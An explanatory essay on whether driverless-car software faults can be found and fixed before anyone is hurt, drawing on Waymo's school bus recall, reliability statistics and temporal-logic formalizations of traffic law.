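# Can autonomous vehicles be fixed before anyone is hurt?

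## The dispute and the terms it needs

In a driverless car, software does all the driving and nobody, in the car or at a distance, stands ready to take over the driving. Engineers call the hardware and software involved an automated driving system, or ADS. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, has worked on such systems since 2009 and sells rides in them in several American cities. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that together covered more than four million miles a week. Waymo owns those cars and writes their driving software, so it can change how all of them behave with one update, which no taxi firm can do with human drivers. People disagree about how much this ability is worth, and in particular about whether a company can use it to remove dangerous faults before they hurt somebody or only afterwards.

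### A stopped school bus in Atlanta

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator aboard came out of a side street in Atlanta, to the right of a stopped school bus. American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out from the left side. While the sign is out, other traffic must generally wait, because children may be crossing. Many buses also have a crossing control arm, a bar at the front bumper that keeps children far enough ahead of the bus for the driver to see them.

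The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report. According to NHTSA's opening file, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car first stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and down its left side past the stop arm. It hit nobody. Waymo said the car had approached from an angle at which the lights and sign were not visible, and had kept a safe distance from the children, according to a Reuters story reposted on Slashdot as *US Investigates Waymo Robotaxis Over Safety Around School Buses*.

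The news appeared on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, under the headline *US probes Waymo robotaxis over school bus safety*. A user called krisoft opened the discussion optimistically, arguing that robot drivers are easier to correct than human ones. Punishing a human driver corrects one driver at most, and awareness campaigns, enforcement and higher fines are expensive, slow and need repeating. With a robot driver, the company develops a fix and installs it on every car. If the engineers also add a regression test, which they rerun on every new version of the software, they can make sure the old fault does not come back.

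A user called themafia answered, "You have to know what you're fixing first," and predicted "a lot of code in blood". The phrase plays on the old saying that safety rules are written in blood, meaning that somebody had to die before anybody wrote them down. Themafia argued that human drivers are not especially bad, and that the difficulty is the road itself, where many kinds of users do different things at once with only some regulation.

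In one of several replies, a commenter wrote that the law already specified what a car should do at a stopped school bus, so nobody had to be hurt to find out. The commenter added that this incident had hurt no one, and that work on a fix began after people saw the cars break the rule and the company heard about it. The user jefftk generalized this to explain why Waymo had driven so much with so little harm, saying that the company learns from close calls and that its cars go slowly enough in doubtful situations that a mistake carries little risk. Themafia still would not extrapolate from a service that ran in such a limited area.

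A user called MindSpunk disagreed, writing that "this is exactly how the aviation industry works" and that flying is one of the safest ways to travel. Another user, programjames, added that the traffic rules for human drivers were also written after people were hurt or killed, and that humans are worse at adopting the fixes.

These replies are less consistent with each other than their authors seem to have thought. Jefftk denies that the lessons come from people being hurt. MindSpunk accepts that they do and argues that the lessons are worth the harm. That may concede more than necessary, since aviation also collects reports of events in which nobody was hurt.

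### Incident, failure mode, cause, harm

Much of the misunderstanding in this dispute comes from confusing incidents, failure modes, causes and harm. Suppose a supermarket's sliding door starts to close on a man with a walking frame, who steps back just in time. That event is an incident. Over the following week, the staff work out that the door closes on anybody who needs more than four seconds to cross the threshold. This is the failure mode, a repeatable way of going wrong in a situation they can describe. A technician then finds the cause, which is that the sensor detects people approaching but not people standing in the doorway, where a timer takes over. The incident caused no harm, but on another day the same failure mode, from the same cause, could break somebody's hip.

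Everybody already knew the expected behaviour, which is that doors should not close on people. They could not have learned about the four seconds from that, and certainly not about the timer. Staff who know about the four seconds but not the timer can already do something useful, such as wedging the door open at busy hours.

Monday's event was a harmless incident, meaning that the machine behaved wrongly but injured nobody. It was also a near miss, because the door narrowly avoided hitting someone. If the door had shut too early with nobody in the doorway, the event would have been a harmless incident but not a near miss.

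In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about the school buses, NHTSA asked separately for the causal factors, the failure mechanisms, the failure modes and the risk to safety. The distinction matters because one failure mode can have more than one cause. For example, Waymo's cars had been hitting chains, gates and similar barriers. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, the software sometimes failed in detecting the object and sometimes in responding after it had detected it, so fixing detection alone would not have prevented all the collisions.

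### Three claims inside one objection

Themafia's objection is short, but it packs together claims that can be true or false separately:

- **The knowledge claim:** nobody can fix a failure mode without knowing what it is.
- **The road claim:** that knowledge comes only from failures on public roads.
- **The injury claim:** the road failures that teach anything are the ones that injure somebody.

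The prediction that someone will be hurt first follows only if all of these claims are true. In the supermarket, the knowledge claim is true, because no technician could target a repair until somebody had worked out the four seconds. But the installers could have asked a colleague to shuffle through the door the day before opening. They would then have found the fault with no customer in the building, and the road claim (or its supermarket equivalent) would be false. If they ran no such test and the fault first appeared on Monday, then real use did reveal it, but the injury claim is still false because the man stepped back. So one can agree that "you have to know what you're fixing first" and still reject the prediction.

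The real cases show that the injury claim is not true of every fault. The barrier collisions led to a recall, although no injuries were associated with them, and the Atlanta bus incident led to a federal investigation although nobody was hurt. But themafia wrote "a lot of code", and a couple of harmless cases cannot refute a claim about quantity. Judging that claim would require knowing how many of a fleet's dangerous failure modes come to light in testing, how many through harmless incidents, and how many through injuries. Nobody in the thread offered figures. The proportions may also differ by severity, so that the faults found through harmless incidents are mostly ones that would never have killed anybody.

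Waymo's own statements support both sides of the road claim. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo argues that no developer can find every rare situation on the road, and that simulation produces some of the rarest before a car meets them. It also says there is "no substitute" for driverless miles, because they reveal novel situations that simulations and human supervisors mask. These claims can both be true, but Waymo has an interest in promoting both its simulator and its very large mileage, and it doesn't report how many failures each has revealed.

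The knowledge claim also needs a small qualification, because engineers who train a system on more and better data may remove failures that nobody had listed. They cannot tell that they have done so, because nobody can check that a particular failure is gone without being able to describe it.

### How the cars drive

How the software works determines what it takes to know a failure. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) outlines the company's system. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) feed a model that combines their signals into a picture of the objects around the car. A second model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets scenes that call for more general knowledge. For example, the car should turn round if a vehicle ahead is on fire, even if the lane is physically clear. The software uses the output of both models to predict what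 other road users will do and to generate a trajectory, the path the car will follow. A separate onboard validation layer then checks the trajectory.

Machine learning produces much of this behaviour. Engineers train a model on recorded and simulated driving, and what it learns is spread across many numerical weights, so no single weight contains a rule such as "wait for the bus". If a programmer wrote the rule by hand, it can be found in the code and edited. The two approaches are not always separate. Waymo describes its validation layer as a backstop that enforces hard physical limits and traffic laws, but says the layer also uses learning techniques.

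Some of Waymo's competitors rely on a single "end-to-end" model that takes in sensor data and puts out driving commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that this introduces risks, since even the best models produce false outputs and a car on the road can't discard one and try again. He is talking about his rivals, so his claim warrants some skepticism. Still, if engineers can see how the system classified an object and where it predicted the object would go, they have a place to start diagnosing a failure.

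People also help while the cars are driving. When the software cannot resolve a situation, it can send a question to a remote assistance worker. Waymo says these workers do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. They answer specific requests, and the software may use or reject their advice. About 70 were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, or roughly one for every 43 vehicles. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven companies about remote assistance, says workers give approvals and clarifications in difficult or confusing situations, and calls the role important and little understood. NHTSA asked Waymo what part remote assistance plays in the decision to pass a stopped school bus. If a worker's bad answer contributed to an incident, new driving software alone may not fix the problem.

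Finally, every such system has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the places, times and conditions for which its makers designed it. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) tie all safety claims to the ODD, since a car that is ready for dry suburban streets may not be ready for anything else. The company can also reduce risk without repairing anything by shrinking the ODD.

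### How the fleet changes

A change starts when a person or program detects bad driving. Webb and colleagues describe a field safety programme that, after a release, gathers concerns from employees, riders, the public and suppliers. Waymo also runs a model it calls the Critic over its driving logs to flag poor behaviour. Engineers then have to identify the failure mode behind the incident and, if they can, its cause. If the part at fault is learned, Waymo says they generate better alternatives to what the car did and use them as training data. They then test the changed software in simulation, where the Critic checks the result.

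The next step is approval. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out Waymo's guidelines for this step. As the title indicates, the company looks for an absence of unreasonable risk, which is a less demanding standard than an absence of all risk. After approval, the new version goes out to the cars over the air, meaning by wireless connection.

In December 2023, Waymo cars in Phoenix collided twice with a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle across two lanes. Waymo told ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because the pickup's orientation persistently didn't match the tow truck's. The company reported the collisions to police on 11 December and began deploying a fix on 20 December.

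The school bus problem took longer to resolve, and its cause was more unusual. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account. The fault made a car that had stopped, or was stopping, for a school bus set off again before the bus had finished its stop. Waymo had designed the software to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses, and this caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the bus's way and moved it. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo installed a correction on all affected cars in November. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA later opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy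 worked, because most of the violations came after that correction.

According to Waymo, its August software release introduced the fault behind the Atlanta incident. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known event came on 22 September, although NHTSA thought earlier similar incidents were likely when it opened its investigation. This timeline is nearly the opposite of what one commenter in the thread took the incident to prove, that rare faults can take years to appear. Krisoft's argument leaves out the fact that an update can spread a mistake to every vehicle as fast as a fix, and that a regression test for the last failure will not necessarily catch the next one.

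US law calls such a correction a recall, meaning a manufacturer's formal report and remedy of a safety defect. When Waymo filed its first recall, it explained that manufacturers usually use recall notices to tell owners to get a repair, whereas it was using this one to tell the public about a software update already on its way to its own cars (Waymo, 2024).

A recall can also begin before a fix exists. In 2026 Waymo reported that its cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. The remedy was still under development, according to NHTSA, so Waymo tightened the weather limits on where its cars could operate and updated their maps. Every affected vehicle had those changes by 20 April. This is an interim restriction, which leaves the fault in the software but makes the cars less likely to encounter floods.

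## The view that failures must be seen before they can be fixed

Themafia predicted "a lot of code in blood" but gave little argument for it. Safety engineers have made a better argument. Nobody can list in advance everything that happens on a road, and some dangerous situations are so rare that a fleet can drive for years before encountering them. If there are enough of these situations, a company that fixes every failure it sees will still keep finding new ones in service.

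### Why nobody can finish the list

An engineer who designs lifts can list most of what goes wrong with them, from frayed cables to arms caught between the doors. Vehicle safety standards also concentrate on identified hazards, and they assume a person is supervising. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that removing the driver greatly widens what safety has to cover, especially because the car works in an "open world" where unfamiliar things keep turning up.

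Some of those things are strange. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, recalls stop signs at naval air stations that tell drivers to yield to crossing jet fighters. But ordinary things in unusual combinations cause much of the trouble. Someone with a hand on the pole of a stop sign may be a pedestrian, in which case the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. Or it may be a construction worker holding up the sign, in which case the car should wait until the worker turns it to "slow". Any decent set of training data contains people, poles and stop signs, but not every arrangement of them. Twenty features that are each either present or absent give more than a million combinations, even without counting speeds and distances.

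Software that learns from examples can also fail where no person would expect it to. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because nobody had trained it in rain or near construction sites. Koopman therefore calls a situation an "edge case" if the training data under-represent it, even if it is common on the street.

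That definition helps explain how a car can fail at something as familiar as a school bus, which Tech Brew (2026) points out is too common to be an edge case in the usual sense. Koopman also says that any mistake without an equipment defect is an edge case by definition, which seems too broad. Waymo traced its school bus failure to a software release, and it isn't obvious that more pictures of buses would have prevented it.

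Some kinds of failure come as a surprise. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former senior safety adviser to NHTSA, gives the example of phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. By May 2022 the agency had received 758 complaints about it in two Tesla models, and the cause was still unknown when the article appeared. Those Teslas had driver assistance, with a human responsible for the driving, but the article says self-driving cars from many manufacturers have also braked this way.

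### What the industry's standard concedes

Carmakers' standard ISO 21448 covers cases where every part of a car works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. Older safety standards deal mainly with breakdowns, such as a failed sensor. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, list ISO 21448 among the newer approaches that engineers have adopted because the long-standing ones work poorly for machine learning.

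The standard sorts situations into four areas, according to whether the developers know about the situation and whether the car handles it safely. The examples here do not come from the standard.

| | The car handles it safely | The car does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Developers know about it** | A car ahead brakes on a dry road | Standing water on a fast road, once Waymo had recognized the problem but before it had a remedy |
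| **Developers do not know about it** | Two people in a pantomime horse cross the street, and the car stops for them as it would for anybody | A waiting car sets off again beside a stopped school bus, before anybody has noticed that it does so |

Developers can deal with a known unsafe situation by changing the design or restricting where the car drives. They can't do either for an unknown situation until they find it, so they search for such situations. The standard calls for evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low, not proof that no unknown unsafe situations remain, because nobody could prove that.

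The industry's own standard therefore accepts that failures must be known before they can be fixed. It also shows how imprecise the word "known" is. Waymo knew about stopped school buses but not that a waiting car might set off again, so even a company with a long catalogue of situations can miss an important detail.

### How long a rare failure stays hidden

Suppose that a failure mode appears, on average, *r* times per mile. The chance that it stays away for one mile is 1 − *r*, and the chance that it stays away for *M* miles is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *M* times. For small *r* that is very nearly exp(−*rM*), so the chance that it has appeared at least once is

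1 − exp(−*rM*).

This assumes that the miles are independent and that conditions stay the same. *Software reliability* provides some experimental support for using the formula on software faults. Researchers ran a program repeatedly on independently generated inputs and found that the times between failures very nearly followed the exponential pattern. Individual errors had widely different failure rates.

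At four million miles a week, roughly what Waymo's fleet covers, the formula gives these chances of having seen a failure mode at least once:

| How often it appears | After a week | After a year | After ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Once in 10 million miles | 33% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Once in 100 million miles | 4% | 88% | Nearly 100% |
| Once in a billion miles | 0.4% | 19% | 88% |
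| Once in 10 billion miles | 0.04% | 2% | 19% |

A failure that happens once in ten million miles has a 95% chance of appearing within about seven and a half weeks. A failure that happens once in a billion miles takes three billion miles, or more than fourteen years, to reach the same chance of appearing. Waymo had only about an 18% chance of encountering any particular failure of that kind in its first 200 million driverless miles, even if the software had never changed.

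A failure that occurs once in a billion miles would happen about once in five years in Waymo's present fleet, but it matters because the companies intend to grow. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, and if one system did all that driving, the failure would happen about 3,000 times a year.

A company can use the same formula to work out what it may conclude from not having seen a failure. If an event has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* trials without it is about exp(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is ln 20, or about 3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three: if something hasn't happened in *n* independent trials, its probability is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 200 million miles without a particular failure, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure happens less than once in about 67 million miles, but not that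 it never happens.

Engineers sometimes use a blunter version. In the mailing-list discussion *What do we know about software reliability?*, Jones (2020) quotes another member's summary of a paper by the reliability researcher Bev Littlewood: after *n* hours without a failure, there is about a 50% chance of a failure in the next *n* hours, subject to some obvious provisos.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that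 distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before selling the cars to the public.

Waymo's fleet now drives about four million miles a week and can cover 275 million in about sixteen months, so that requirement is much less of an obstacle than it was. But a single death during the test would raise it to about 435 million miles, and measuring the death rate to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion, or 42 years at the same pace.

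In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to another mailing list, Koopman (2025) calls the paper dated. Koopman points out that each change to the software or the surroundings may make earlier miles less relevant, and that the human death rate is hard to determine. A participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* replied that the calculation is still useful because it assumes ideal conditions, and a safety claim that fails even then is clearly overoptimistic. The reply is persuasive for the present dispute, since Koopman's complications mostly make it harder to prove safety from miles driven.

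But these numbers are also a problem for this view. At the death rate of human drivers, four million miles a week would produce a death about every 23 weeks. Engineers who learned only from deaths would learn about one failure mode at a time, roughly twice a year. They could learn more from injuries, which are more frequent, but if a fleet improves quickly, its engineers must be learning mostly from something else.

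### Many rare failures at once

A car with a handful of rare failure modes and a car with a hundred thousand of them may have records that look the same at first. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, illustrates this with two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The developers test each car for a billion miles and fix every problem that occurs.

The first car has 100 possible surprises, each coming up once in 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, each one happens about ten times, and with luck the developers fix them all. The second car has 100,000 possible surprises, each coming up once in 100 billion miles. Its developers also deal with about a thousand surprises in the same test, but nearly all are different, and they are only 1% of the total. After a thousand successful repairs, the second car goes 1.01 million miles between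 surprises instead of 1 million.

Statisticians call the pattern in the second car a heavy tail. Each kind of event is rare, but there are so many kinds that together they account for much of the risk. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a post on Koopman's blog, warns that such a tail could make a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing unworkable. Koopman's slides put a question mark after the suggestion that the real world has a heavy tail. *What’s Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post that uses self-driving cars as an example, makes the stronger claim that long tails "cannot be handled by iterative improvement". Whether that is true depends on how the failure rates are spread, which people have measured in other software.

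### What IBM learned from its customers

In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published a study of faults in the company's large software products, to work out when customers should install fixes for problems they had not yet had. As Jones notes, it is one of the few studies with data on how much people used the software, because IBM charged customers by machine use. Adams could therefore estimate how often each fault caused trouble per year of running time, instead of just counting complaints.

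Most faults caused trouble extremely rarely. About a third would each appear roughly once in 5,000 years of running on one machine. IBM could find such faults only because so many customers ran the same software. Across three thousand machines, a given 5,000-year fault would appear about every twenty months. For the same reason, developers learn about faults sooner from a large fleet of vehicles than from a small one.

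A few faults, by contrast, were very troublesome. Linger's *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software* reports that the failure rates in Adams's data spread over some four orders of magnitude, so the worst faults could trouble some user every few hours, while the rarest might take decades to show up. It also cites another study in which under 3% of errors caused nearly two-thirds of reported failures.

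Fixing faults one at a time can bring diminishing returns. If 30 of a system's 1,000 faults cause two-thirds of its failures, fixing those 30 cuts the failure rate by two-thirds. Each of the remaining 970 causes, on average, about one sixty-fifth as many failures as each of the 30 did, so engineers may work just as hard the next year and reduce the failure rate very little.

Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive fixes came from a relatively small number of frequent faults found early. For most faults found later, the typical customer did better to wait until a fault caused trouble before installing the fix, partly because fixes can introduce new faults. This advice does not carry over to cars, because Adams measured how often faults caused failures, not how serious the failures were. A customer can restart a crashed mainframe, but a fault that appears in a car once in a billion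 miles may kill somebody.

In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball explain how this spread of rates slows the improvement of a whole system. The chance that any single fault survives testing falls exponentially. But as testers remove the frequent faults, rarer ones come to dominate, and the system's failure rate falls only in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the amount of testing. They credit Adams with measuring this pattern first. A fleet must therefore double its total driving to halve its failure rate.

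This is much better than Koopman's second car and much worse than the first. It suggests that the forum post overstates its case, because iterative improvement works on a system like IBM's, but with steadily diminishing returns. A fleet that started from 200 million miles and drove four million a week would halve its failure rate in 50 weeks but need nearly nine years to cut it to a tenth of its starting level.

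And the improvement is specific to the conditions in which the testing took place. Brady and colleagues observe that when a thoroughly tested program passes to a new team, the new testers often find important bugs quite quickly. Moving a fleet to a new city is like giving the program to new testers, and may expose failures that did not appear in the old city.

### How bad can the tail be?

A tail of rare failures can't be arbitrarily dangerous if the number of failure modes is limited. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, give a neat proof. A fault with rate λ survives *t* miles of driving with probability exp(−λ*t*), so its expected contribution to the remaining failure rate is λ exp(−λ*t*). If λ is large, engineers have almost certainly found the fault already. If λ is tiny, the fault may well survive but hardly matters. The worst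 case lies between the two, at λ = 1/*t*, where the contribution is 1/(*et*), with *e* about 2.718. A system that started with *N* faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most

*N*/(*et*).

With 1,000 faults and 200 million miles of driving, this guarantees at most one failure every 544,000 miles. The guarantee holds only if engineers fix each fault as soon as it causes a failure, repairs don't affect other faults, and driving conditions stay the same. If engineers need five failures to diagnose each fault, the maximum failure rate is five times higher.

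Nobody knows *N* for a driverless car. Koopman's second car has 100,000 faults, and after a billion miles of testing, the formula guarantees only that its failures will be at least 27,000 miles apart on average, though they were already a million miles apart before testing began. So the theorem rules out an endless supply of serious surprises if a car has few faults, but it offers no reassurance if the car has very many. Bishop and Bloomfield mention the extreme case of infinitely many infinitely small faults, in which testing and repair do not improve reliability at all.

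A company also cannot estimate how many faults remain by counting those it found before release. *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) describes a study of two releases of a large commercial system. Almost all the faults found in pre-release testing were in modules that later showed almost no faults in operation. Fenton and Neil suggest that testers may have worked harder on those modules, but they had no data on testing effort to check this.

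A better clue is whether new kinds of failure keep appearing in service. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind, and he credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose a fleet has had 50 incidents, and engineers find that 12 of them were each the only one of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate is then 12/50, or 24%.

Each of the 50 incidents can be treated as if it had happened last. Twelve of them would then have come as a surprise, because none of the other 49 was of the same kind. So 12 in 50 is a fair guess at the chance that the next incident will be a surprise.

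If engineers fixed all 20 observed kinds of failure perfectly, an estimated 24% of the original incident rate would remain, because that share comes from kinds nobody has seen yet. A fleet that had one incident every 100,000 miles would then have one about every 417,000 miles.

The method can even distinguish between Koopman's two cars, each of which has had about 1,000 surprises after a billion miles. In the first car, hardly any kind of surprise has happened just once, so the estimated chance that the next one will be of a new kind is close to zero. In the second, about 990 kinds have happened just once, so the estimate is 99%. A company with a good incident log could work out which of these cars its own resembles without knowing how many failure modes exist.

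Engineers would have to decide carefully what counts as a new kind of incident before estimating the chance that the next one will be new. If they distinguish incidents by every detail, the next is certain to count as new, but if they label everything "hit something", it never will. The estimate can also use only incidents that somebody noticed, and it does not distinguish a scraped bumper from a dead pedestrian.

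### The step from appearing to injuring

These arguments make a strong case that some failures will first appear in service. Simulation and hazard analysis may find some failures earlier, but with enough rare failure modes and enough miles, others will get through. The mathematics supports only this conclusion, which is weaker than the claim that knowledge of failures comes only from the road. The formulas include how often failures appear but not how often they injure people.

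Suppose that each appearance of a failure mode has a 2% chance of injuring somebody. If a fleet has 100 such failure modes and the company fixes each after its first appearance, about two of them will have injured somebody, which is hardly "a lot of code". But if the company needs ten appearances to notice and repair a failure, the chance of an injury before the repair is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, and themafia's prediction becomes more plausible.

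The figure of one in fifty is invented, and no single figure could be right for every failure mode. A car that brakes for shadows usually injures no one, but one that fails to detect a person lying in a fast lane will probably injure someone the first time the failure occurs.

Koopman, who has done more than most to publicize the heavy tail, doesn't conclude that companies must wait for injuries. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* advises them to fix an edge case the first time anybody sees it, and to look for others that have not happened yet. Koopman observes that aviation would never have become as safe as it is by waiting for planes to crash. Koopman also warns that "getting lucky doesn't scale" and criticizes companies that dismiss a dangerous event because nobody was hurt.

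A car may also handle a situation that nobody foresaw the way people often do, by slowing down or requesting help. Koopman thinks that, because of such situations, robotaxis could not currently operate in general use without remote assistance. But machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so the car may not detect that it needs help.

A further problem with relying on a failure's first appearance to be harmless is that all the cars in a fleet run the same software. This makes the fleet easy to update, but it also means that many cars can make the same mistake at about the same time. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) accepts that watching for unusual events, and responding to near misses before a similar event causes a loss, could be an argument for safety, provided that the argument addresses the chance of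 many cars meeting the same edge case together. A power cut that darkens every traffic light in a city could cause this. If 200 cars then made the same mistake within an hour, and one mistake in fifty injured somebody, the company should expect four injuries before its engineers had time to act on the first report.

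## The view that traffic law already states the right behaviour

One reply to themafia was that the law already specified what a car should do at a stopped school bus. If a rule specifies the correct behaviour, anyone who sees a car break it knows that the car went wrong, whether or not it hurt a child. This reply applies to the injury claim but not to the knowledge claim, since engineers still have to find out that their car breaks the rule, and in what circumstances.

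The reply works best when a rule is precise enough for a computer to apply, as school bus laws nearly are. A company can then check every mile its cars record instead of waiting for a complaint.

### A school bus law as a formula

The Texas version is section 545.066 of the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code*. It applies to a driver approaching "from either direction" a school bus that has stopped on the highway to pick up or drop off a student. If the bus's visual signal is on, the driver "shall stop before reaching the school bus" and "may not proceed until" the bus starts moving again, the bus driver signals the driver to go on, or the visual signal is turned off. A driver need not stop if the bus is on the other side of a physical barrier or similar divider (a left-turn lane does not count), or if it is in a loading zone on a controlled-access highway where pedestrians may not cross.

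Temporal logic is ordinary logic with added symbols for time. G means "at every moment" and U means "until". The other symbols are ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then". The formula also needs four letters:

- *D*, the duty: the car is approaching a school bus that has stopped for students with its signal on, and no exception applies.
- *B*: the front of the car has reached the bus.
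- *H*: the car has halted short of the bus.
- *R*, the release: the bus is moving, its driver is waving the car on, or the signal is off.

One way to write the Texas rule is then

G[(*D* → (¬*B* U (*H* ∨ *R*))) ∧ ((*D* ∧ *H*) → (*H* U *R*))].

The first half means that a car with a duty to stop must not reach the bus until it has either stopped or become free to go. The second half means that once the car has stopped, it must stay stopped until it is released.

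A program can apply this to a recorded drive, which it treats as a series of snapshots. Here are two invented drives past the same bus:

| Time | The bus | First car | Second car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 seconds | Stationary, lights flashing | Slowing, 40 metres short | Slowing, 40 metres short |
| 5 seconds | Stationary, lights flashing | Halted, 8 metres short | Halted, 8 metres short |
| 11 seconds | Stationary, lights flashing | Moving | Halted |
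| 14 seconds | Stationary, lights flashing | Passing the bus | Halted |
| 25 seconds | Stationary, lights off | Gone | Halted |
| 27 seconds | Stationary, lights off | Gone | Moving |

Both cars halt before reaching the bus, so both satisfy the first half. At 5 seconds *D* and *H* are true, so *H* has to stay true until *R* becomes true at 25 seconds. The second car's drive passes because *H* does stay true, but the first car's drive fails because *H* becomes false at 11 seconds. The program can detect this failure without a collision, or even a child present. The first car makes roughly the mistake that led to Waymo's school bus recall.

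Even this simple rule needs interpretation. If a driver stops four cars back from the bus and then closes up a gap in the queue, the formula counts this as a violation, although few police officers would say that the driver had "proceeded". An engineer could limit *H* to cars within, say, ten metres of the bus, but the engineer, not the legislature, would be choosing that number. The formula can also fail a car that waits correctly. If the recording ends while the car is still waiting, a strict "until" counts as false because the release never arrives. Engineers can avoid this by using a weaker "until" that does not require the release to occur.

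### Getting from statutes to software

Researchers have been translating traffic law in this way for some years. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) call traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined", but they still wrote a set of rules for dual carriageways in temporal logic and evaluated them on a public dataset. Maierhofer and colleagues have done similar work for interstates and, in 2022, for intersections, where priority between vehicles makes this harder.

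Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022), in *LawBreaker*, found 60 rules in China's road traffic regulations that constrain a self-driving car. They could translate 57 of them into their own version of temporal logic. One of the exceptions was a duty to obey the instructions of ferry staff, which was too vague to translate. They could test only 24 of the rules, mostly because the simulator's maps lacked things such as railway tracks.

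Some of the 57 rules became precise only because Sun and colleagues chose numbers for them. For example, under Chinese law a car that has already crossed the stop line when the light turns yellow may continue, but the law does not specify how soon it must do so. The researchers set the limit at two time steps but let users change it, so two companies could both claim to check the same law and disagree about which cars had broken it.

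The researchers then built a program to search for violations by Apollo, a self-driving system made by the Chinese company Baidu. The program generates simulated traffic situations, keeps the ones that come closest to a violation, and varies them to get closer still. It scores how close the car came to a violation, as well as recording a pass or fail. For example, a car that reaches 85 kilometres an hour where the limit is 80 has broken the limit by 5. A similar score for the school bus rule could identify a car that stopped legally but only a hand's width from the bus.

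Apollo broke 14 of the 24 rules, and 173 of the test cases also involved an accident. In one simulation the car hesitated at a yellow light for so long that it crossed on red. In another it rushed a yellow light, although it had room to stop, and crashed. Sun and colleagues point out that some violations led to no accident, so a test for collisions alone would have missed them.

The search improved only modestly on random testing. In three kinds of traffic situation, it found on average 23.5 to 25 of the 82 possible ways for the newer version of Apollo to break the rules, compared with 18.75 to 21.25 for randomly generated tests. Much of the benefit seems to have come from having a legal test to apply to each drive.

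But the researchers tested only the part of Apollo that decides what to do. Its perception software was still under development, so they gave the system the true positions of everything in the simulation. The results therefore don't show whether the car would have detected the traffic lights.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which engineers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, takes a different approach. It replaces vague duties, such as keeping a safe distance, with distances that a computer can calculate. Suppose one car follows another. The car in front might brake as hard as it can, and the car behind needs a moment to respond. The minimum safe gap is

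*d* = *v*₁*t* + ½*at*² + (*v*₁ + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *v*₂²/(2*c*),

or zero if that comes out negative. Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *t* is the response time, and *a* is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time. After that the rear car brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most *c*. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third gives its stopping distance afterwards. The last term subtracts the distance that the front car covers while it stops.

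For two cars travelling at 20 metres a second (about 45 miles an hour), the safe gap is about 29 metres if *t* is half a second and *a*, *b* and *c* are 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared. If *b* is 8 instead, the gap is only 13 metres. Mobileye's engineers proved that cars which all follow rules of this kind will not collide, as long as the assumptions about braking and response hold. The proof is useful, but somebody still has to decide how hard a car can be relied on to brake, and in this example lowering *b* from 8 to 5 more than doubles the safe gap.

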